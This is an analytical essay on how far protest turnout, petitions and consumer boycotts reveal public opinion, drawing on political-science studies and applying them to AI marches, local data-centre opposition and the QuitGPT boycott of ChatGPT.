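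Broockman and Skovron tentatively suggest that politicians are misled by who contacts them. In districts with a Republican member of Congress, 43% of Republican residents said they had contacted their representative, compared with 30% of Democrats. Republicans therefore made up 62% of the people making contact, but only 50% of residents.

This skew would lower Republican politicians' estimates, but it looks too small to explain their errors. Suppose a Republican politician treated the people who made contact as a fair sample of the district, and Republican residents were 50 points less favourable to background checks than Democrats. The extra 12 points of Republicans would lower the politician's estimate by only 0.12 × 50 = 6 points, whereas Republican politicians' estimates were 42 points too low.

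Contact about guns in particular is more lopsided. Among gun owners who belong to the National Rifle Association, 46% had contacted an official about gun policy, nearly four times the 12% among people without guns. But opponents of background checks would have to be almost six times as likely as supporters to make contact for 84% support to look like 48%, and not every NRA member is an opponent. Broockman and Skovron say that they treat contact as a stand-in for a wider set of activities, including town hall meetings, and that it probably doesn't explain the whole error.

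Later work found the same error in other countries but cast doubt on the explanation for it. Pilet, Sheffer and colleagues (2023), in *Do Politicians Outside the United States Also Think Voters Are More Conservative*, interviewed 866 politicians in Belgium, Canada, Germany and Switzerland, and found that 81% overestimated how conservative the public was. (On immigration, though, Canadian and German politicians thought the public more liberal than it was.) But on most issues, citizens with conservative views were no more likely than those with liberal views to say they had contacted a politician in the past year, with pensions the main exception.

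Part of the error may come from the way researchers ask. In an experiment reported in *Beyond the mean*, Dias, Lucas and Sheffer (2026) asked 788 Canadian local politicians to place the average constituent on a left-right scale and to draw how all their constituents were spread along it. The drawings showed about half as much conservative bias as the single guesses. The politicians also tended to begin their drawings with constituents close to their own position, which suggests that people like themselves come to mind first. Dias and colleagues think this helps explain why politicians on the right make bigger errors, because projecting their own views adds to the conservative bias, while for politicians on the left it counteracts that bias.

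People outside elected office make similar mistakes. Niskanen Center's *Elites Misperceive the Public* describes research by the political scientist Alexander Furnas, who found that government officials, lobbyists and media figures assume the public agrees with them more than it does. Staff at an AI company may well do the same. If so, they could misjudge the public even without protests, and a protest by people very unlike them might improve their picture of public opinion.

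These studies therefore don't prove that listening to activists causes the misjudgement, but they show that years of meetings, calls and letters are not enough to teach a motivated person what the majority thinks. Yet Broockman and Skovron cite field experiments in which a few dozen calls from constituents, or a single poll, changed how legislators voted. A legislator who gets forty calls usually doesn't know how the callers compare with the district, whereas a decent poll comes with an estimate of its error.

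### Does protest say more when it comes from people with less?

The evidence so far suggests discounting what activists say because the well-off are over-represented, but the political scientist LaGina Gause argues that legislators have reason to pay more attention to protesters with fewer resources. *Revealing Issue Salience via Costly Protest* (Gause 2022) starts from the idea that protesting is harder for people with less money and spare time. A group short of both can manage to protest only when an issue matters a great deal to it, so its protest is better evidence of strong feeling than one by a group that can easily protest about things it barely cares about. *The Advantage of Disadvantage*, a book-length version of the argument, adds that a legislator who ignores such protesters also risks their opposition at the next election.

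Gause tested the theory with roll-call votes in Congress during the 1990s and protests reported in the *New York Times*. Legislators were more likely to support the preferences of protesters than those of people who hadn't protested. They were also more likely to side with protesting groups that were poor, grassroots or from racial and ethnic minorities than with better-resourced protesters.

This is evidence about what legislators do, and it fits the theory that they treat how hard it is for people to protest as a sign of how much those people care. It isn't direct evidence that the poorer protesters cared more. Legislators might have responded to the same protests because they were already sympathetic, or because the protests a national newspaper chose to cover were unusually large or dramatic. Gause also doesn't claim that the protesters' views were widely shared, so the theory can help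 estimate how strongly people hold a view, but not how many hold it.

It is useful for a developer to ask what these particular protesters gave up to attend. If fifty content moderators lose a shift's pay to protest outside an AI company, the company learns more about how much they mind than it would from a protest by fifty software engineers who can make up the hours later.

The burden of attending also keeps people away, however. In the exponential model of turnout, if opponents would give up one hour on average, raising the burden of a march from five hours to eight cuts turnout by a factor of 20. A poor neighbourhood and a rich one with identical opinions could then produce crowds of 10 and 200. Someone who only counts heads will underrate the poor neighbourhood's opposition, so protest can correct the bias towards people with resources only if observers know about the difference in burden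 and allow for it.

It's also unclear how much of the imbalance comes from obstacles an organiser could remove. During the pandemic, most of the Californian cities let residents speak at council meetings by video or telephone, and many later stopped. Martin and Venugopal used the different stopping dates to estimate the effect of remote access. Ending it reduced the number of speakers but didn't clearly change the mix of people who spoke, except perhaps by age. So having to travel kept some people from speaking, but it apparently wasn't the main reason speakers were whiter and more often male than voters in general. Verba and colleagues would probably look next at who felt confident enough to speak and who had been asked to.

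### What do we know about people who march over AI?

Nobody seems to have published a survey of the people at an AI march, though it wouldn't be hard to do. Sociologists have surveyed marches about other causes by having interviewers move through the crowd and approach people at regular intervals. If interviewers had approached a random 100 of the 300 people at the peak of London's February march, and all 100 had answered, they could have estimated the share who paid for a chatbot to within about 8 percentage points.

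So far, the evidence consists of impressions from people who were there. A speaker at a Stop the AI Race march in San Francisco in 2026 thought that most of the crowd considered AI quite likely to go rogue and kill everyone. Many had apparently never come to earlier protests by groups such as PauseAI, and the speaker guessed that timing and branding had made the difference. London's February march seems to have attracted a broader crowd. Transformer's reporter expected everyone to be talking about that week's dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, but the protesters they asked hadn't been following it. Some had come because they thought people mostly used AI for frivolous things such as memes. Both observers could easily be wrong about the proportions, since they relied on the people they happened to know or talk to.

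The San Francisco speaker also wrote that, despite the flyers and promotion, almost everyone seemed to have come because they knew someone else who was going. The speaker compared it to getting people to see your band at the local bar, where the audience is whichever friends and friends of friends you can drag along. This fits the finding by Verba and colleagues that many people stay out of politics because nobody asked them.

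If that's how people come to march, turnout partly measures the size of the organisers' social networks. Suppose two cities each have 100,000 people who want to slow AI down. In one, 200 of them know an organiser, and in the other 2,000 do. If a quarter of the people who know an organiser march and nobody else does, the marches will have 50 and 500 people. A developer comparing the crowds would think the second city had ten times as many opponents, when both have the same number.

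The same doubt applies to the growth of the London marches. According to Transformer, a PauseAI protest in the summer of 2025 drew a few dozen people, and the February march about eight months later drew 300. In between, PauseAI gained a partner, Pull the Plug, whose co-founder also co-founded the climate group Extinction Rebellion. The second group's contacts could account for much of the rise even if public worry about AI had not grown, though it may have grown too.

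Networks also tend to contain people of similar ages, jobs and beliefs. If a march reported as 300 people is made up of sixty groups of five friends, a developer may learn little more from it about the range of opinion in a city than from sixty individuals.

### How many random people is a biased crowd worth?

The statistician Xiao-Li Meng worked out how much damage this kind of selection does. In *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (2018), he considers any set of people who answer a question, however they came to answer it, and compares their average with the average for the whole population. Let f be the share of the population who answer, and σ the standard deviation of the view in the population. Let ρ be the correlation between answering and holding the view. If people who hold the view are more likely to answer, ρ is positive, and if answering has nothing to do with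 the view, it's close to zero. Then

error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

A simple random sample of n people has a typical error of about σ / √n. The effective sample size is the value of n at which the two errors are equal. Setting them equal and squaring both sides gives

n_eff = [f / (1 − f)] × 1 / ρ²

Even very small correlations matter. Suppose 1% of the American electorate, about 2.3 million people, answer a political survey, and the correlation between answering and supporting a candidate is 0.005. Then n_eff is 0.0101 / 0.000025, or about 404, which means the 2.3 million answers would be about as accurate as those of 404 people chosen at random.

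Meng later helped test this on vaccination surveys, where official records gave a nearly correct figure for comparison. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimated US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three surveys that asked American adults whether they'd had a first dose of a Covid vaccine. The largest recruited people through Facebook and got about 250,000 responses a week. In May 2021 it overestimated uptake by 17 percentage points. A Census Bureau survey with about 75,000 responses every two weeks was 14 points too high. A survey by Axios and Ipsos, with about 1,000 responses, was much closer.

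An error of 17 points is roughly what one would expect from a random sample of eight or nine people. A correlation of only about 0.01 was enough to produce it, because the Facebook survey reached only about one American adult in 1,000 each week. Treating the 250,000 responses as a random sample would have given a margin of error of 0.2 points, and the actual error was more than 80 times that.

The Boston housing comments were much worse. Among comments that took a side, 81% opposed the housing, while 44% of voters had opposed the housing law. If those two figures measure the same thing, the error is 37 points, and

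n_eff = (0.44 × 0.56) / 0.37² ≈ 1.8

The planning boards heard roughly 4,000 comments. These were about as good a guide to what voters wanted as asking two voters chosen at random.

### What a petition can and can't establish

Most petitions offer no way to disagree, which makes them an extreme case of the same problem. If only supporters sign, treating the signatures as a poll would put support at 100%, regardless of how many people signed or what share of the population supports the demand.

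To find n_eff we need ρ. The covariance between signing and supporting is the share who do both, minus the share we would expect to do both if the two were unrelated:

f − f × p = f(1 − p)

Signing has a variance of f(1 − f) and supporting has a variance of p(1 − p). The squared correlation is the squared covariance divided by the product of the variances:

ρ² = f²(1 − p)² / [f(1 − f) × p(1 − p)] = f(1 − p) / [(1 − f)p]

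When we put this into Meng's formula, f cancels:

n_eff = [f / (1 − f)] × [(1 − f)p / (f(1 − p))] = p / (1 − p)

So the effective sample size, n_eff, depends only on the share of the public that supports the demand, not on the number of signatures. If half the population supports it, n_eff is 1, and a petition with a million names estimates public opinion no better than one randomly chosen person would. One person's answer gives an estimate of either 0% or 100%, which is off by 50 points either way when true support is 50%. The petition gives an estimate of 100%, which is also off by 50 points. If 90% support the demand, n_eff is 9, and if 10% do, it is about one ninth.

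The number of signatures on a petition doesn't show how widely the public supports its demand unless we know how signing relates to support. Few people would consciously read a petition as a poll showing unanimous support, but a headline saying that a million people have demanded something can lead readers to infer that support is widespread.

A petition establishes a minimum level of support. If a million different British residents sign one, and they understand and mean what they sign, then at least 1.4% of the population supports the demand. The true figure could be anywhere from there to nearly 100%, so the petition is almost no help in working out what most people want. The minimum is much more useful when the population is small. If 3,000 of the 5,000 people who live near a planned data centre sign a petition against it, then on the same assumptions at least 60% of them oppose it, and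 no survey is needed to show that opponents are a majority.

A minimum count can also be enough when a decision doesn't depend on what the majority wants. Suppose an AI company plans to remove a feature that would be worth keeping if 20,000 subscribers used it. If 30,000 subscribers sign a petition saying they use it, and the company can check that the accounts are real, that should settle the question, even if the other 970,000 subscribers have never heard of the feature.

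## Does protest turnout track what the wider public thinks?

Protest turnout could be useful even if nobody can work out from it how much of the public supports the protesters. If turnout rose whenever opposition to AI grew and fell whenever opposition shrank, a developer could use it to follow the trend in public opinion.

Turnout is a guide to public opinion only if protest reveals opinions people already hold. The same march might also change opinions, which would make the crowd partly a cause of the opinion the developer wants to measure. Its size might also depend on things other than opinion, such as the weather, the news or how well the organisers did their job.

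### What did the Leipzig marches reveal?

The best-known case of protest revealing what the public thinks comes from East Germany. In June 1953, half a million people joined a revolt. The state crushed it, and mass demonstrations were unheard of for the next 36 years. In the autumn of 1989, people in Leipzig marched on thirteen Mondays in a row. According to Lohmann's 1997 essay on the revolution, turnout peaked on 6 November, a few days before the Berlin Wall fell, at more than 300,000 in a city of about half a million.

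Lohmann (1994), in *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades*, analysed 42 of these Monday demonstrations, which came in five cycles between 1989 and 1991. In an informational cascade, people learn from what others did before them. Many East Germans had seen some of how bad the regime was, but had little idea how much others had seen. When more people marched than expected, onlookers concluded that discontent was more common than they had thought, and some joined the next march.

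In this model, people change their minds when turnout differs from what they expected, rather than because the crowd is large, so a small march can matter a great deal if nobody expected it. The model also predicts that turnout will fall once the marches no longer provide new information.

Suppose an East German starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that most people want the regime gone. Each Monday she sees a crowd that would be ten times as likely if most people wanted it gone as if they didn't.

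| After | Her estimate of the chance | Change |
|---|---|---|
| No marches | 10% | |
| One march | 53% | +43 points |
| Two marches | 92% | +39 points |
| Three marches | 99.1% | +7 points |
| Four marches | 99.9% | +1 point |

The fourth march might be the biggest, but someone who watched the first three learns almost nothing new from it. If people march partly to show each other how things stand, they have less reason to come to a fifth.

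Turnout in Leipzig did follow this pattern. It surged while the regime was still in power, and after the regime's position had collapsed, the demonstrations died what Lohmann calls a slow death. Judging public opinion by crowd size in 1990 would have wrongly suggested that East Germans were becoming more supportive of their state, which ceased to exist that October. A fall in turnout at AI marches could be just as misleading if it came after companies or governments had already understood the protesters' message.

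The evidence for Lohmann's account is weaker than the fit suggests, because nobody has a good record of what East Germans privately thought from week to week. A state youth research institute did run polls, on paper and in groups to keep answers anonymous. The samples usually exceeded 1,000 people but weren't representative by Western standards. A representative survey of 1,300 Leipzig residents wasn't done until late 1990, when everyone knew the marches had succeeded, and Lohmann called the potential for hindsight bias "mind-boggling".

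Other explanations also fit the rise and fall. Gorbachev's reforms in the Soviet Union made it less dangerous to protest in East Germany, so some of the people who marched in 1989 may have wanted to for years. People also tend to stop demanding something once they have it, so turnout could have fallen even if there was no cascade.

The Leipzig crowds were also unusually informative because people had reason to hide their opinions, marching was frightening, and Lohmann believes the public was largely unaware of the polls. In Britain, anyone who worries about AI can tell a pollster without risk, and newspapers will print the result, so a march there adds much less information about how many people agree.

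### Rain on the Tea Party

A protest that changes minds poses a different problem. The Tea Party, a conservative American movement against taxes and government spending, held its first big coordinated rallies on 15 April 2009, the day tax returns were due. An estimated 440,000 to 810,000 people took part. Republicans then did very well in the 2010 congressional elections, but that alone doesn't show the rallies helped. Conservative places would have had both bigger rallies and more Republican votes even if the rallies had no effect.

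Madestam, Shoag and colleagues (2013), in *Do Political Protests Matter?*, got round this by looking at where it rained that day. Rain keeps people at home whatever their politics. Wetter regions may vote differently from drier ones, so the researchers used weather records from 1980 to 2008 to compare counties where rain was about equally likely. Chance then determined which of those counties got rain on 15 April 2009. The wet and dry counties had also voted similarly in 2008, as expected if they differed only by chance.

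Rain roughly halved attendance. It also had effects that lasted well over a year:

- In a survey of about 1,100 people in October 2010, strong support for the Tea Party was about 6 percentage points higher in districts that had been dry, compared with an average of 12%. (The margin of error is wide, with a 95% interval from about 1 to 11 points.)
- People in those districts were also about 6 points more likely to oppose raising taxes on incomes above $250,000.
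- Where it had been dry in 2009, the rallies of April 2010 were about twice as big.
- Republican candidates for the House of Representatives won the votes of about an extra 1% of the population in dry counties, with no clear change in the Democratic vote.

As a check, Madestam and colleagues repeated the analysis with rainfall on other days between 1980 and 2008. None of those days produced a combined effect as large as the day of the protests did.

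Dividing the extra votes by the extra protesters gives about twelve votes per additional protester. That figure assumes that rain affected votes only through attendance, but rain might also have affected press coverage directly or made the rallies less inspiring. The differences between wet and dry places don't depend on this assumption, so they are better evidence than the figure of twelve.

The study gives a reason to be careful about using crowd size to measure public opinion. Rain of a tenth of an inch or more halved attendance at Tea Party protests compared with dry places where opinions were much the same. Judging support by attendance would have made the Tea Party seem twice as popular in the dry places.

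By the following year, the dry places had more supporters, so the bigger rallies there did reflect a difference in opinion, but the first rallies had helped to create that difference. If a developer polls a city after a large march and finds that residents share the marchers' views, the poll doesn't prove that residents already held those views, because the march may have influenced them. The developer also needs a poll from before the march to compare it with.

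The results also don't fit Lohmann's model well. Members of Congress from districts that had dry weather for the protests voted more conservatively in both 2009 and 2010, and the gap didn't shrink. Sensible observers should ignore the part of a crowd's size that comes from the weather, since it isn't evidence of anyone's preferences. Even if a politician were misled at first, the effect should fade as better evidence comes in.

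Madestam and colleagues think the rallies mattered because people met there and went on to form local groups. Politicians may also have misread the turnout by not accounting for rain, but that wouldn't explain why residents' own views had changed a year and a half later.

Opinion doesn't always move steadily in the protesters' direction. *Weather to protest*, by Bouke Klein Teeselink and Georgios Melios, also used rainfall, to study the Black Lives Matter protests and the 2020 presidential election. They found that the protests first set off a conservative backlash but eventually raised the Democratic vote and shifted beliefs about racial inequality. A poll taken during the backlash could therefore have suggested the opposite of the protests' eventual effect.

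### Fourteen waves of protest, and one that coincided with a change in opinion

Researchers may be more likely to study protests that seem to have changed something. To avoid picking out famous cases, Gethin and Pons (2024), in *The Limited Effects of U.S. Protests*, started from a database of nearly all protests held in the United States between 2017 and 2022. They identified 14 waves of protest, on subjects including the environment, gender equality, guns, immigration and race. The protests caused a lot of online activity but had minimal effects on public opinion and political behaviour. The exception was the wave of Black Lives Matter protests after a Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd in May 2020.

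An earlier version of the paper, *Social Movements and Public Opinion in the United States*, describes the method. Gethin and Pons compared opinions across the country before and after each wave of protests began. Because an event such as Floyd's killing can change minds by itself, they also looked separately at waves that organisers had planned months ahead, such as the later Women's Marches. They then tested whether opinion changed more in counties with protests than in counties without them. One of their surveys, Nationscape, interviewed nearly 500,000 adults between July 2019 and January 2021, so they could detect small changes.

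Gethin and Pons found that tweets and Google searches about the subject of a protest wave rose sharply when the wave began, then returned to normal within about two weeks. Policy views hardly changed. The researchers could rule out an average shift of more than about one percentage point in counties with protests compared with other counties.

After George Floyd's killing, liberal answers to questions about race rose by about 4 points nationally. They rose only 1 or 2 points more in counties with protests, and that gap disappeared when the researchers accounted for other differences between the counties, so they couldn't rule out that people were reacting to the killing and the news coverage of it rather than to the protests. The later version of the paper reports that these protests increased support for the Democratic Party and legislative activity on racial issues.

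Size doesn't explain why the Floyd protests were different. The Women's March of January 2017 drew more people within two weeks, over 4 million, but had no consistent effect on attitudes.

Protest turnout can reveal public opinion without changing it. Suppose 70% of people in one county support stricter gun laws and 40% in another, and the first county holds a much bigger march. If both figures are the same afterwards, the march had no effect on opinion, but its size still indicated which county had more supporters. A protest that changes nobody's mind is easier to use as a measurement, because opinion doesn't shift while the developer is measuring it.

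To find out whether protests reveal opinion, researchers would need to compare the size of protests with the level of support in different places, rather than with changes in support. Gethin and Pons adjusted for a county's Democratic vote in 2016, its share of Black residents and its share of graduates because all three were strongly correlated with how much protest it had. All 14 protest waves they studied had liberal aims, so this is roughly what we'd expect if places with more support had more protest. But graduates also tend to protest more whatever the cause, and a populous county is more likely to have at least one protest, so the correlation doesn't show how closely turnout follows opinion.

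Turnout can be a very poor guide to how public opinion changes over time. The database records fewer than 30,000 people at the Women's March of October 2020, less than a hundredth of the number in January 2017. The real fall was probably smaller, because more than half of the events have no headcount. The pandemic also kept people away. But even a very large fall in turnout wouldn't show that Americans had lost nearly all their interest in women's equality, because the 2017 march drew people who wanted to protest publicly around the time of Donald Trump's inauguration.

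Several differences may explain why the Tea Party rallies apparently had much larger effects than these waves. The rallies were the start of a movement, and many of the people who went had never been involved before, whereas several of the 14 waves were repeats. Madestam and colleagues also looked at opinion a year and a half later, while Gethin and Pons mostly looked at the following weeks and months. Part of the gap could also be chance, since the Tea Party survey had a wide margin of error. *Do protests work?*, a critical review of the best research on the subject, puts 90% on protests being effective in certain contexts, but considers it unclear how well the results generalise.

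Most marches probably make little difference to public opinion, but early ones in a new movement may matter more. The AI movement is still new, so a developer shouldn't assume that an AI march will shift opinion or that it won't.

### Do small AI marches mean that few people are worried?

London's AI marches grew from a few dozen people in the summer of 2025 to 300 in February 2026 and, by the higher estimate, around a thousand on 21 November. On 5 December, hundreds joined the March Against The Machines, organised by Extinction Rebellion and Pull The Plug, according to Mills.

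The sharp drop in turnout over two weeks is more likely to reflect different organisers reaching different people than a sharp drop in worry about AI. The organisers' demands also differed, as the December march was for regulation and against the rapid expansion of data centres, rather than for a pause.

Pull The Plug's sign-up form let people choose a bloc to join, such as climate, anti-racist, LGBTQ+, trade union or student. A developer could learn more about what brought people to the march from the number who chose each bloc than from the total, though only about those who filled in the form.

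National polls have found majorities worried about AI. How strongly a protest turnout of only a thousand counts against those polls depends on how well we can predict what share of worried people will march.

Suppose a developer starts at even odds between 60% of people in Britain being worried and only 20%. It guesses that one worried person in 30,000 will come to a march, which would give a crowd of 1,400 in the first case and about 470 in the second. But that guess could easily be out by a factor of ten in either direction. If we treat the error as a bell curve on a scale where each step is a factor of ten, the likelihood of a given turnout is proportional to

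e^(−d²/2)

where d is the number of steps between the actual turnout and the expected one. A crowd of 100 is 1.15 steps below 1,400 and 0.67 steps below 470. The two likelihoods are then proportional to 0.52 and 0.80, which gives a likelihood ratio of 0.65 and lowers the probability that 60% are worried from 50% to 39%. The last column of the table repeats the calculation for a developer who can predict the share to within about a factor of two.

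| Turnout | Chance that 60% are worried, if the guess is typically out by a factor of ten | The same, if it is typically out by a factor of two |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 39% | under 1% |
| 1,000 | 51% | 62% |
| 10,000 | 63% | over 99% |

If the participation rate is only a rough guess, even a tiny march should hardly change the developer's mind about how many people are worried. A march of 100 would be close to proof that the lower figure was right if the developer had a good estimate of the rate. The argument from small crowds therefore assumes that we know the participation rate fairly precisely. The Women's March suggests we don't, since turnout for the same cause varied about a hundredfold in less than four years.

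A small march is better evidence against the claim that a large part of the public is desperate to stop AI. If even 1% of British adults had known about the march, been able to get there, thought it would help and cared enough to give up a Saturday, hundreds of thousands of people would have marched in London. But many people who care that much may never have heard of PauseAI, or may think a march in London has no effect on companies in San Francisco.

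### Why might protests over data centres be easier to read?

Opposition to data centres is different because the people a site affects live in one place. They usually know about the proposal, and the planning meeting is a short drive away. That removes two of the main reasons objectors don't turn up, so a developer may be able to predict the participation rate much better than for a national march. It can also poll the same few thousand residents and compare their answers with the turnout.

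A march through London against data centres is evidence about a national campaign, since those who join it may live nowhere near a data centre. A packed meeting in a town with a proposed site is better evidence of what people there think.

Even local protest needs a correction for who turns up. At the Boston-area housing meetings, opponents seemed to comment about 5.5 times as readily as supporters. If the same were true of a data centre, a meeting at which 80% of speakers objected would have four objectors for every supporter, but the town would have only

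4 / 5.5 ≈ 0.73

opponents for every supporter. That means only about 42% of residents with an opinion would be against it. About 85% of speakers would have to object before the meeting suggested a majority. If 95% did, the estimate would be about 78%, and the protest would be fairly good evidence that most of the town was opposed. The ratio for data centres could well differ from the one for housing, and a poll of residents in a few towns that have held meetings would provide a better figure.

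The poll has to cover the same issue as the protest. As with housing in Massachusetts, someone can support data centres in general and still object to one nearby, so a national poll wouldn't show whether a hostile meeting reflected local opinion. The closest comparison would be a poll of randomly chosen people living within a few miles of the site, covering the project, its likely effect on their bills and water, and what the town would get in return.

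Counts of local campaigns and blocked projects are hard to interpret. A rise from 50 campaigns to 100 might mean people had turned against data centres, but if companies had proposed three times as many sites, the share that met organised opposition would have fallen by a third. Whether a project is blocked or delayed also depends on who has the power to stop it. A few well-organised residents with a good lawyer can hold up a project that most of their neighbours want, and a town that is almost unanimously opposed may have no legal way to refuse. Companies also abandon sites for commercial reasons, such as a long wait for a grid connection, and local campaigners may get the credit. A developer that wants to know what residents think would learn more from ten towns where it has both a poll and an attendance count than from a national total of cancelled projects.

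## What have boycotts and user revolts told AI companies?

If thousands of people announce that they are cancelling a product, the company can check its sales records to see how many did. Outsiders rarely see such records, but economists have obtained shopping data for one heavily publicised boycott. Those data show how far the public argument can differ from what customers do.

### The boycott that raised sales

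In July 2020 Robert Unanue, the chief executive of the Latin food company Goya, praised President Trump at the White House. Many Latino leaders called for a boycott. Trump's supporters answered with a "buycott", buying Goya's products to show support for the company. The news coverage suggested Goya was in trouble. According to Kellogg Insight's *How Much Do Boycotts Affect a Company's Bottom Line?* (2023), more than 1,500 stories had Goya in the headline, and only 18 mentioned the buycott.

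Liaukonyte, Tuchman and Zhu (2022), in *Spilling the Beans on Political Consumerism*, studied the shopping records of 33,486 households that had bought a Goya product at least once in 2019 or 2020, adjusting for prices, the season and the pandemic. Goya's sales rose by 22% in the two weeks after Unanue's remarks and returned to normal within three weeks.

Goya's sales rose by 56.4% in heavily Republican counties. Bronnenberg and Dubé (2023), in *Comment on "Frontiers: Spilling the Beans on Political Consumerism"*, point out that sales also rose by 9.2% in heavily Democratic counties, even though social media chatter about the boycott was 75% greater than chatter about the buycott. The boycott did have some effect, as SciTechDaily describes a modest fall in sales in heavily Democratic counties that outlasted the buycott and persisted for up to eight weeks. But Latino households, Goya's most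 valuable customers, didn't buy less.

Part of the explanation is that Goya had far more non-customers than customers. Only 7% of American households bought Goya regularly, and only they could buy much less of it, while almost anyone could buy a can. Imagine 1,000 households, of which 70 buy a can of Goya beans every week. If ten of the 70 join the boycott, Goya loses ten cans a week, but it recovers those sales if ten of the other 930 households each buy a can a week. A buycott by one non-customer in 93 would therefore hide a boycott by one customer in seven in the sales figures.

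A boycott's effect on sales also depends on how easily customers can switch. Liaukonyte told MPR News, for *Bud Light sales dip after trans promotion* (2023), that the Goya boycott hurt the company's beans, which have close substitutes, more than its adobo seasoning, which has fewer. In sales data, a furious customer with no good alternative may look the same as one who never heard about the controversy.

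Sales aren't a reliable count of supporters either. Trump and his daughter Ivanka both posed with Goya products, and Bronnenberg and Dubé suggest that this may have worked like celebrity advertising, attracting buyers who had no political motive. Liaukonyte, Tuchman and Zhu concede in their *Rejoinder* (2022) that they can't rule this out, but argue that advertising would probably have raised sales for longer than three weeks.

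Bronnenberg and Dubé also doubt that the boycott's main aim was to reduce sales, since activists mainly wanted Goya to discipline Unanue. Goya's board voted to censure him less than six months later, so the boycott may have succeeded in putting pressure on the company even though sales went up.

Subscribing to a chatbot is more like subscribing to Spotify than like buying beans. In January 2022 the musician Neil Young removed his songs from Spotify over Covid misinformation on Joe Rogan's podcast, and #DeleteSpotify spread on Twitter. Liaukonyte and colleagues checked card payments from a panel of 1.56 million Americans. The number of paying subscribers kept growing at the same rate as before, and the boycott tweets faded within two weeks. The data didn't cover people who used the free version, for whom leaving was easier. Paying subscribers would have lost their playlists by leaving, so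 the continued growth doesn't show that few of them were annoyed.

The main counter-example is Bud Light, which conservatives boycotted in April 2023 after the brand worked with a transgender influencer. *Lessons from the Bud Light Boycott, One Year Later* (Liaukonyte, Tuchman and Zhu, 2024) reports that sales fell by 28% over three months. Other light beers are close substitutes, so even mildly annoyed drinkers could switch. The fall is therefore better evidence that many people objected than that they objected strongly.

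### How many people quit ChatGPT?

The largest boycott of an AI product so far is QuitGPT, a campaign against OpenAI's chatbot. It began in early 2026, after records showed that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had each given $12.5 million to a pro-Trump fund. TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott* put the signatures at just over 17,000. The campaign grew much faster after 28 February, when OpenAI announced that it would supply models for the US military's classified network. Its rival Anthropic had just lost a Pentagon contract because it wouldn't allow its AI to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that kill without human oversight. (Employees elsewhere in the industry signed a letter supporting Anthropic.)

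Within days, QuitGPT claimed 1.5 million participants. Farrant's *'Cancel ChatGPT'* explained that this figure covered people who had cancelled a subscription, signed up on the campaign's website or merely shared a boycott message. The claim soon rose to 2.5 million. FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* described these as people who had cancelled, pledged to stop using ChatGPT or shared the news.

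Some reports presented these as counts of people who had left. The Business Standard's *Over 2.5m users boycott ChatGPT after OpenAI-Pentagon deal* reported that 2.5 million users had left, and MediaPost's *#QuitGPT Is A Real Protest* reported that 1.5 million had cancelled paid subscriptions. The organisers later gave a far lower figure. In *Raving Against the Machine*, an interview with Psst.org, a group that helps technology workers disclose information, they said that 4.5 million people had joined through social media and the petition. They estimated that the campaign had directly caused over 200,000 cancellations, or about one for every 22 people who joined.

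ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users, so 2.5 million participants would be at most one in 360 of them. Only subscribers could cancel, and the technology blogger Alberto, in *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?*, put their number at about 50 million, including 35 million individuals. If the organisers' estimate of cancellations is right, about one individual subscriber in 175 cancelled. If each had been paying $20 a month, OpenAI would have lost about $4 million a month, against a revenue target for 2026 of roughly $30 billion.

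Cancelling was also easy. Alberto quotes the historian Rutger Bregman, an early supporter of QuitGPT, who argued that it had potential because effective boycotts are narrow and easy, with plenty of good alternatives. That ease may well help with recruitment, but it makes each cancellation weaker evidence of strong feeling.

### What happened to ChatGPT's usage?

Sensor Tower, a company that estimates app use, provides evidence that doesn't depend on the organisers. Lee (2026) published the company's figures for the days around the deal in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*.

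| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| US uninstalls of ChatGPT, Saturday 28 February | up 295% on the day before |
| One-star reviews of ChatGPT, same day | up 775% on the day before |
| US downloads of ChatGPT, same day | down 13% on the day before |
| US downloads of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, same day | up 51% on the day before |
| US daily users of ChatGPT | down 2% on the previous week |
| Worldwide daily users of ChatGPT, Monday 2 March | up 3% on the day before |

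The 295% figure became the best-known statistic about the boycott. It means nearly four times as many people removed the app as on the day before, but Lee doesn't say how many people that was. If one user in 5,000 normally removes the app each day, the surge would have raised that to about one in 1,250. Over the four days from 28 February, uninstalls averaged three times their usual level, which is equivalent to eight extra days of normal uninstalls. Someone who removes the app can still pay for the service, use the website or reinstall the app a week later.

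Still, the surge is good evidence that the deal upset some users. Rivals' gradual improvement might explain a steady rise in uninstalls, but not a quadrupling on the day of an unpopular announcement. Daily user counts are a better measure of how many people left. ChatGPT's US users fell by 13% on the Saturday and another 5% on the Sunday, but most of that was probably the usual weekend dip, since the number was down only 2% from the previous week.

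Later figures need adjusting for ChatGPT's growth. The Verge's *ChatGPT downloads are slowing* reported that uninstalls in April were 132% higher than a year earlier. But ChatGPT's monthly users had grown by 78%, and more users will normally mean more uninstalls. Per user, the rise was

2.32 / 1.78 ≈ 1.30

or about 30%. Futurism gave the increase for March as 413%. If user growth in March was somewhere between January's 168% and April's 78%, uninstalls per user were about two to three times as high as a year earlier. So the reaction lasted longer than a weekend, but much of it had faded by April.

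### Did Claude's new users come from the boycott?

Claude seemed to benefit. It became the most downloaded app in the United States on the Saturday, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that by 2 March Claude's free users had grown by more than 60% since the start of the year and its daily sign-ups had quadrupled.

Those percentages are large partly because Claude started small. Sensor Tower estimated that ChatGPT's mobile audience was 60 times the size of Claude's. On Monday 2 March, Claude's daily users rose by 10% and ChatGPT's by 3%. If the same ratio held for daily users, ChatGPT gained 18 times as many people that day as Claude did:

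(60 × 0.03) / (1 × 0.10) = 18

Even if Claude had doubled its audience entirely with people who had abandoned ChatGPT, ChatGPT would have lost less than 2% of its own.

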